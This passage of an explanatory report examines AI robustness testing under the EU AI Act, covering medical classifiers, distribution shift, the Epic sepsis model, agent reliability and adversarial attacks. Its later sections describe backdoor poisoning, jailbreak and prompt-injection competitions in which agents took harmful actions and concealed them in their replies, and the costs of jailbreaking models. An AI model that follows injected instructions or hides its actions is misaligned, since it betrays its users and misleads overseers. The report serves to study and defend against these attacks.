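| What the researchers changed | Six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths | The population of patients |
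| What they measured | Ability to separate sick from healthy before and after, and the share of attacks that succeeded | Ability to separate sick from healthy before and after |

Both research teams could truthfully say that they had tested robustness, though they tested for different failures. A kidney-cancer classifier could withstand every attack in the first study and still fail on patients from another country, and the tuberculosis classifier could do well in the United States yet be trivially easy to fool.

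The comparison is good evidence that somebody has to choose the test, but weaker evidence that the context determines which test to choose. Hospitals in many countries might use a kidney-cancer classifier, and an attacker could alter a chest X-ray as easily as a tissue image. The two teams may just have been interested in different problems. If so, a standard for medical imaging should require both tests, and it could do that without a separate document for each disease.

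There is a reasonable case for keeping the law general. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, and specific thresholds are easy to get wrong. Suppose the law required every diagnostic system to be 95% accurate. If only 1% of patients who have a chest X-ray have pneumonia, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate and passes without detecting a single case. Requiring 95% sensitivity, meaning that a system detects 95% of cases, would exclude that program, but it might also keep a useful classifier out of a hospital where doctors find only 85% of cases. The same article of the Act also has to cover software that ranks job applicants. Technical experts know more about each technology than legislators do, and they can revise a standard faster than the EU can amend a law.

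That defence depends on the standards being more specific than the law, and so far they mostly aren't. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". Tamponi and colleagues find parts of the Commission's guidance hard to reconcile with each other. Its Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but also wants them prescriptive enough to guide the choice of tests. In its formal request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission goes further than the research centre. It allows for specifications for particular uses and expects at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

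Tamponi and colleagues were waiting for the third part of the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which now exists in draft. It sets out a methodology for assessing robustness with statistical methods. This should help a provider design a sound test of a neural network, but it does not cover other kinds of AI or specify how much loss is tolerable.

As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that would supply shared principles and vocabulary. Under these, standards for each domain would list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute methods and experience between official updates. Providers could also test systems under realistic conditions in regulatory sandboxes supervised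 by a national authority.

Their diagnosis is convincing, but the full remedy looks slow. The committee has not finished one general standard on robustness in more than three years, so it is unlikely to produce a dozen specialised ones by 2028. The repository could be ready sooner, but providers' contributions to it would only be informative and would give no presumption of conformity. Even a general standard could help considerably if it required every provider to state the target, modifier, domain and tolerance before testing, and to justify each in writing. The provider would still choose them, but an assessor could see and dispute those choices.

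### One product from principle to test

Suppose a manufacturer wants to launch the X-ray classifier in the EU after 2 August 2028. Because the classifier is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is high-risk under Annex I. The guidelines state that accuracy matters especially where lives are at stake, and ALTAI includes a prompt to define risk levels. The first number appears when the manufacturer starts working through the Act itself. The figures below are invented.

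| Stage | What the Act provides | Number the manufacturer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The remaining risk must be acceptable | At most 90 missed cases per 1,000 pneumonia patients |
| Test plan (Article 9) | Metrics and thresholds defined beforehand | Sensitivity of at least 91% on every scanner |
| Range of conditions (Article 15(1) and (4)) | "Appropriate" robustness; "as resilient as possible" | 12 scanner models |
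| Size of the test | No figure | 100 pneumonia patients per scanner |
| Fallback (Article 15(4)) | Backup plans are one option | A radiologist takes over when the confidence score is below 80% |
| Attacks (Article 15(5)) | Measures "where appropriate" | Changes of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixel |
| Instructions (Articles 13 and 15(3)) | Declared accuracy and robustness | 94% on the best scanner, 91% on the worst |
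| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | A monitoring plan | An investigation if sensitivity drops by 2 points |

Some of these numbers follow from others. Once the manufacturer accepts 90 missed cases per thousand, the minimum sensitivity must be 91%. Other numbers, such as the number of patients in the test, look like technical details but can decide whether the classifier passes. Suppose its true sensitivity on one of the scanners is 88%, so it should fail. In a test on 100 pneumonia patients, it will still find 91 or more of them about 23% of the time, by luck. With 1,000 patients, the chance of passing by luck is well below 1%. The larger test also costs roughly ten times as much, so a manufacturer that would rather not discover a problem has good reason to choose the smaller one.

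An assessor from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national authority to certify products, then reviews these choices. The assessor can reject the test as too small or the tolerance as too generous. Without a harmonised standard for robustness, however, the assessor has no official figure to compare with the manufacturer's, and two notified bodies might reach different conclusions about the same classifier. If the eventual standard lets manufacturers set the figures, the manufacturer could keep its own and also gain a presumption of conformity.

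Suppose a larger test does reveal the 88%. The manufacturer can collect more images from that scanner and retrain the classifier, which takes months. It can also change one line in the instructions, so that the intended use covers only the other eleven models. The classifier then meets its own threshold on every scanner in its declared domain. A hospital that owns the twelfth model has to buy another scanner, do without the classifier, or use it against the instructions.

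## Stable performance when conditions change

An X-ray classifier can do worse on a new scanner if that scanner's images differ from the ones it learned from. Engineers call this difference distribution shift, and it is a common reason that systems accurate in testing become unreliable in use. The European guidelines call for both accuracy and reliability. For language models, reliability also means getting the same task right every time.

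### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a developer draws training and test cases from a distribution *P*, while the cases in actual use come from a distribution *Q*. Each case has an input *x*, such as an X-ray, and a correct outcome *y*, such as "pneumonia". A loss function *L* puts a cost on each error. The expected loss of a model *f* in the two settings is:

R<sub>P</sub>(f) = E<sub>(x,y)~P</sub>[L(f(x), y)]

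R<sub>Q</sub>(f) = E<sub>(x,y)~Q</sub>[L(f(x), y)]

A model is accurate in testing if R<sub>P</sub> is low. Its performance is stable if R<sub>Q</sub> exceeds R<sub>P</sub> by no more than the tolerance for every *Q* in the domain. Adding more test cases from *P* makes the estimate of R<sub>P</sub> more precise, but it doesn't help estimate R<sub>Q</sub>.

Distribution shift means that *P* and *Q* differ as joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, distinguish three sources of it:

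- covariate shift, a change in the inputs, p(x);
- prior probability shift, a change in how common each outcome is, p(y);
- concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x).

These affect the classifier differently. To illustrate covariate shift, suppose it errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older ones. If a fifth of the patients at the first hospital are older, its error rate there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. At a second hospital, where three-fifths are older, it is 11%, although the classifier is as accurate as before for patients of any given age. The developer can predict the 11% without any diagnoses from the second hospital by weighting each test case by q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how common such inputs are at the second hospital and p(x) is how common they are at the first. This method fails for a scanner that never appears in the test data, because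 there are no cases to weight.

To illustrate prior probability shift, suppose the classifier detects 94% of pneumonia cases and clears 90% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 94 sick and 90 healthy people per thousand, so about half of its alerts are right. If only 1% have pneumonia, it flags about 9 sick and 99 healthy people per thousand, and fewer than one alert in eleven is right. The overall error rate rises only from 9.6% to 10.0%. A developer who monitored only that rate would miss the problem, even though radiologists might stop reading the alerts because so many are false.

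In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same image changes. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, some images that used to count as pneumonia no longer do. This change can't be detected from the images alone, so someone has to supply new diagnoses.

Medical imaging algorithms often perform worse when conditions change. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% did worse on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a 2019 contest on skin lesions in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on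 a set closer to what clinics see.

### Detecting a shift and repairing it

The most direct way to check whether a system still performs well is to compare its predictions with outcomes as the outcomes come in. This catches every kind of shift that hurts performance, but confirmed outcomes often arrive late or never. Which other checks can be used instead depends on what has changed.

| Shift | How to detect it | What reduces the damage |
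|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Compare recent inputs with the training inputs | Reweight the training data, or add cases from the new group and retrain |
| Prior probability | Track how common the outcome is | Adjust the alert threshold to the new rate |
| Concept | Compare predictions with newly confirmed outcomes | Collect new outcomes and retrain |

Real shifts rarely belong to just one type. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained separate models for each year to predict deaths in hospital, then tested each model on all twelve years. Both the records and the models' performance fell into two groups, before and after the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, which has about 68,000 codes instead of 13,000. The two groups appeared even though the researchers had merged the codes of both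 systems into broad chapters to reduce the effect of the change. A change in how diagnoses are recorded can therefore degrade a medical model even if the patients stay the same.

It is hard to predict which changes will matter. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a shift detector and tested it on a model that predicted death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector does not need to know what happened to patients. It checks whether the distribution of the model's outputs differs between recent and earlier patients. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and after one of these shifts the model's AUC for diseases of the nervous system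 fell by 0.26.

Detecting a shift also depends on the time window. Comparing the whole COVID-19 period with earlier years showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

The same study found that training on combined data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, and that retraining whenever the detector found a shift improved performance during the pandemic.

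More elaborate methods may work little better than retraining a model on newer data. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. An adaptation method that used data from 1,500 recent patients, without their diagnoses, did about as well as ordinary retraining on data up to 2016.

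### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, sells a model that predicts sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had adequately evaluated it.

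*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such an evaluation at the University of Michigan's hospital. The retrospective study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

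Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Doctors had already recognised many of the patients whom the model caught. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. In a reply printed by TechTarget, Epic argued that clinicians might otherwise have missed these patients. That is a fair point, since a single early warning can save a life. But only about one in 38 flagged hospitalisations involved such a patient, and tired staff may ignore the alert for that patient.

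The University of Michigan's own account, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributes the problem to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor is already worried. This explanation differs from the common use of the case as an example of distribution shift.

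Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may be because prediction is harder early in a stay, when fewer test results exist. But the model and the hospital stayed the same, and the results span every AUC Epic reported. Much of the disagreement was about what Freiesleben and Grote call the target.

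Conditions changed for a widely used sepsis model when COVID-19 reached US hospitals in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April after nurses complained. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

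Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in another health system, so its scores could not influence treatment.

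| Evaluation | Version | What counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | Billing codes; onset when a clinician intervened | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | Clinical criteria; scores before onset | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Scores before the criteria were met | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Scores before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |
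| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | One clinical definition, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | The same | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Three official definitions, one health system | 0.85–0.94 |

The second version is clearly better than the first, and it keeps most of its advantage when the comparison uses only scores from before clinicians first suspected sepsis. But its performance still varies with the hospital and the definition of sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers advise every hospital to validate the model locally. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

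### Success on every run

A sepsis score is a single number from a fixed formula, but a language model can work as an agent that plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a booking system, and takes many steps towards a goal. An agent may complete a task one day and fail at the same task the next, so its average success rate is not enough to judge whether people can depend on it.

The measure pass^k, which Yao and colleagues used in 2024 with their customer-service benchmark τ-bench, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

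pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8, the probability that all eight attempts succeed, of 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which for the same agent and eight attempts is above 99.99%. Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent gets the same request from eight customers needs pass^k.

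For a whole benchmark, pass^k is an average over tasks, so it can differ between two agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks and never the other ten has a pass^8 of 90%, while an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 43%. The first is much easier to work with, because staff can learn which ten tasks to do themselves.

Estimating pass^k requires running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k). Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate instead gives 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Estimating pass^8 from only five runs requires assuming that the runs are independent.

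The broadest measurements so far come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The team kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, as well as five rewordings of it. In further runs, the team made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data, but did not include deliberate attacks.

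They score consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. For rewordings, they divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75.

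Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a problem.

Most agents performed well despite broken tools and changed data formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. When a request contained typos and abbreviations, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest the difference arises because τ-bench's airline booking system allows only a few valid actions, whereas a slight misreading of an open question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

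Rewording a question can also make it easier. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording, written by a language model, mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which removes two steps of the reasoning. If many rewordings make tasks easier, models are more sensitive to wording than the scores suggest.

By the researchers' overall score, agents' reliability has not kept pace with their capability. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

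Part of this gap comes from how the score works. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling broken tools and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The consistency score also does not rise just because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on a task scores 0.64 both times, although its pass^8 rises from one in a hundred million to 43%. An airline would call the improved agent far more reliable. The finding is still serious for anyone who wants to let agents work unsupervised, because a tool that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when no one does. But the finding rests on two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and one agent setup for each.

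### Identical prompts, different outputs

Conventional software is usually reproducible in the European guidelines' sense, and so is a classifier whose developer has frozen it after training, at least on the same hardware. But language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

The first source of variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

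The second reason remains even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the batch size and chip scheduling can change the order in which numbers are added. The differences are tiny, but they can determine which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Every later token depends on that choice, so an agent may enter a different search query and read different pages.

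Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that variation between runs would come from such causes. Users could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so some of the inconsistency measured in those models may be ordinary random choice. On GAIA, the web pages may also have changed between runs.

Variation in a system's outputs matters when it changes the result, or when an auditor has to reconstruct why the system did what it did. Some variation is harmless. Two correct answers in different words serve a customer equally well, and a travel agent can search for flights in any order.

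A bigger obstacle to reproducing a test is that the model itself may have changed. Many companies use a language model over the internet, and the provider can replace it with a new version. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose the old version solved tasks 1 to 90 of a hundred, and the new one solves tasks 11 to 100. Both score 90%, but the new version fails ten tasks that customers relied on.

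A test result is evidence only about the version of the model that was tested. A company that depends on a model can ask its provider for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It can also keep its test tasks, run them several times after every update, and compare the results task by task. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) recommends tracking versions of both data and models so that engineers can repeat an old test and find out what changed. A customer that cannot get the old model back can only compare the new results with its own records.

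## Resistance to deliberate attack

Distribution shift is usually an accident, but an attacker searches for the inputs on which a system fails. A weakness that would affect one patient in a million by chance can affect every patient an attacker chooses. The European guidelines recommend "resilience to attack", and the AI Act lists several kinds of attack that providers must guard against. Neither text specifies how to measure this resilience. Researchers agreed on a measure for image classifiers years ago, but they have none for language models.

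### Worst-case loss

Let *x* be an X-ray, *y* the correct diagnosis and δ a change that an attacker makes to the image. The worst-case loss of a model *f* on that X-ray is the largest loss that any change up to a bound ε can cause:

max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(f(x + δ), y)

The size of a change, ‖δ‖, can be measured in several ways. The most common test uses the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm) and sets the limit ε to 8/255. Computers usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every pixel by up to eight levels, about 3% of the scale, which a person would hardly notice.

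Average loss and worst-case loss can differ greatly. Suppose a million changes to an X-ray lie within the bound, and the classifier errs on ten of them. An engineer who tries changes at random will see about one error in 100,000 attempts and conclude that the classifier is nearly perfect. But the worst-case loss is that of a misdiagnosis, because an attacker needs to find only one of the ten. Passing a test with random noise is therefore poor evidence that a system can resist an attack.

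Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst-case losses:

min<sub>f</sub> E<sub>(x,y)~P</sub>[max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(f(x + δ), y)]

In adversarial training, the software searches at each step for a small change to each training image that makes the current model err, then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. The search is approximate, so the model learns to resist the changes that the search happens to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called adversarial training the most successful practical defence to date. They also warned that one usually cannot tell whether a prediction is robust, only that a particular attack failed to change it.

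### The cost in accuracy

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, here with the change to each pixel value limited to ε = 8/255 of its full range.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
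|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The highest-ranked model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It seems to lose only about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy compared with an undefended model, but the comparison favors it because it is a far larger network and its developers added 300 million synthetic training images.

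*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The best undefended classifier is 99.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the highest-ranked defended model makes more than twelve times as many errors on the same unaltered images.

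A hospital might reasonably decide against adversarial training for its X-ray classifier, because the training would probably make the classifier miss more pneumonia patients in everyday use, and an attack might never come. A bank that screens payments for fraud faces attackers every day, so it could choose differently.

Robust accuracy also tends to fall when someone finds a better attack. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks but 73.10% under a stronger one, and so lost first place. Four other published defences have a robust accuracy below 2%. Robust accuracy depends even more on the bound, ε. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the robust accuracy of one training method fell from 76% to 62% to 42% as ε rose from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255.

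Perfect robust accuracy is probably out of reach. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some altered images fool people too. The paper also describes failures that fall outside the usual bound on pixel changes. Shifting or rotating a picture can mislead leading models, and changing its colours while preserving its brightness can push accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. These pictures look much the same to a person, although their pixel values differ greatly. Pichler and Tagliaferri argue more generally in *Robust Classification in ML* (2026) that human judgements of similarity have a different structure from mathematical distances between images.

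### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated bound will alter a model's answer, even if the change comes from an attack not yet invented. Randomised smoothing can provide one for any classifier. To classify an X-ray, for example, the software makes many copies of it, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer.

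Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common answer, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change shorter than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>))

Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm), with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, then:

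R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the X-ray moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small distance, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "healthy", a change of length *d* lowers the share of copies labelled "pneumonia" from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − *d*/σ) at worst. With σ = 0.5, this bound falls to 0.5 at *d* = 0.64, where "pneumonia" can lose its majority. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside, so it applies to very large networks.

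A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels to one pixel value, or of 16 levels to each of a hundred values. Changes spread over the whole picture must be much smaller at each value to stay within the radius. Altering every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by a single level produces a change of length about 1.5, well outside the certificate. Rotations and changes of colour usually fall outside it as well.

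The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is constant, so a classifier that labels a pneumonia patient "healthy" can have a certificate for that mistake. The software has to estimate p<sub>A</sub>, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that p<sub>A</sub> is at least about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to roughly 0.55. More copies tighten the estimate but take longer to classify. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this slowness as the method's main weakness.

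Certification also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and only 12% of images were both classified correctly and certified.

### Poisoned training data

None of these methods helps much if an attacker tampered with the model before it was finished. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which a system learns. This may make the system worse at everything, which ordinary tests would reveal. It may also create a backdoor, meaning that the system works normally until its input contains a feature the attacker chose.

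Suppose a poisoned X-ray classifier labels an image "healthy" whenever it contains a certain small mark. The hospital's test images do not contain the mark, so the measured sensitivity is still 94%. A robustness certificate for an unmarked image covers the marked version only if adding the mark is a small enough change. A useful guarantee in this case would hold for up to a given number of added or altered training examples, rather than for input changes up to a given size.

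Such a bound is easier to justify for a few thousand X-rays from one hospital, where staff could check each label, than for a language model trained on text from much of the public web. In October 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute said its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests poisoning may be easier than previously believed. A hospital that buys a finished model can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely on the developer's records of where the examples came from and who could change them.

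### Language models have no agreed bound

For images, a small ε roughly guarantees that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Text has no comparable measure. Deleting the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence by removing only three letters, while a translation keeps the meaning even though every word changes. An attacker also does not have to start from a legitimate input and stay close to it, because harmful requests and hostile instructions can take any form.

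Most testing covers two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads the instructions follows them instead of its user's. Without an ε to limit how much an attacker can change the input, testers measure how often attacks succeed or how much effort a success takes.

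The largest counts come from public prize competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that included both kinds of attack, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one limited to prompt injection.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
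| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| What counted as a success | The agent broke a rule it should have kept | Usually a harmful action and a final reply that concealed it |

The tasks and the definition of success were different, so the similar percentages don't mean that nothing changed. The 2025 paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which is not the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. That average was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. When the researchers reused selected attacks from the competition, most models broke nearly every rule tested within ten tries.

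In the 2026 competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lower rate, a persistent attacker has a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, but successes against every model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

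Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. They also found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance, so resistance probably depends more on how developers train and protect a model. When they later reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The lower rate is encouraging, although nobody had adapted those attacks to the newer model.

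Government testers have concentrated on how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said that its staff had found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, including universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. But one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The time also varied by subject, at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

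Later tests followed the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied for the test.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models. The group ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against them, looking for jailbreaks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The group found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would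 cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI rightly cautions that this is "not a certificate of safety". Even if one automated method is expensive, a skilled person might succeed for less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

### The cost in refused requests

A language model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, but it would also refuse every harmless request. The share of harmless requests that safeguards block is therefore the equivalent of an image classifier's lost accuracy on ordinary images.

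The share of requests wrongly refused can be very small. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs little computation screens all conversations and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not block the user. In a silent trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier version. The share wrongly refused must be lower still if any of the flagged requests were real attacks.

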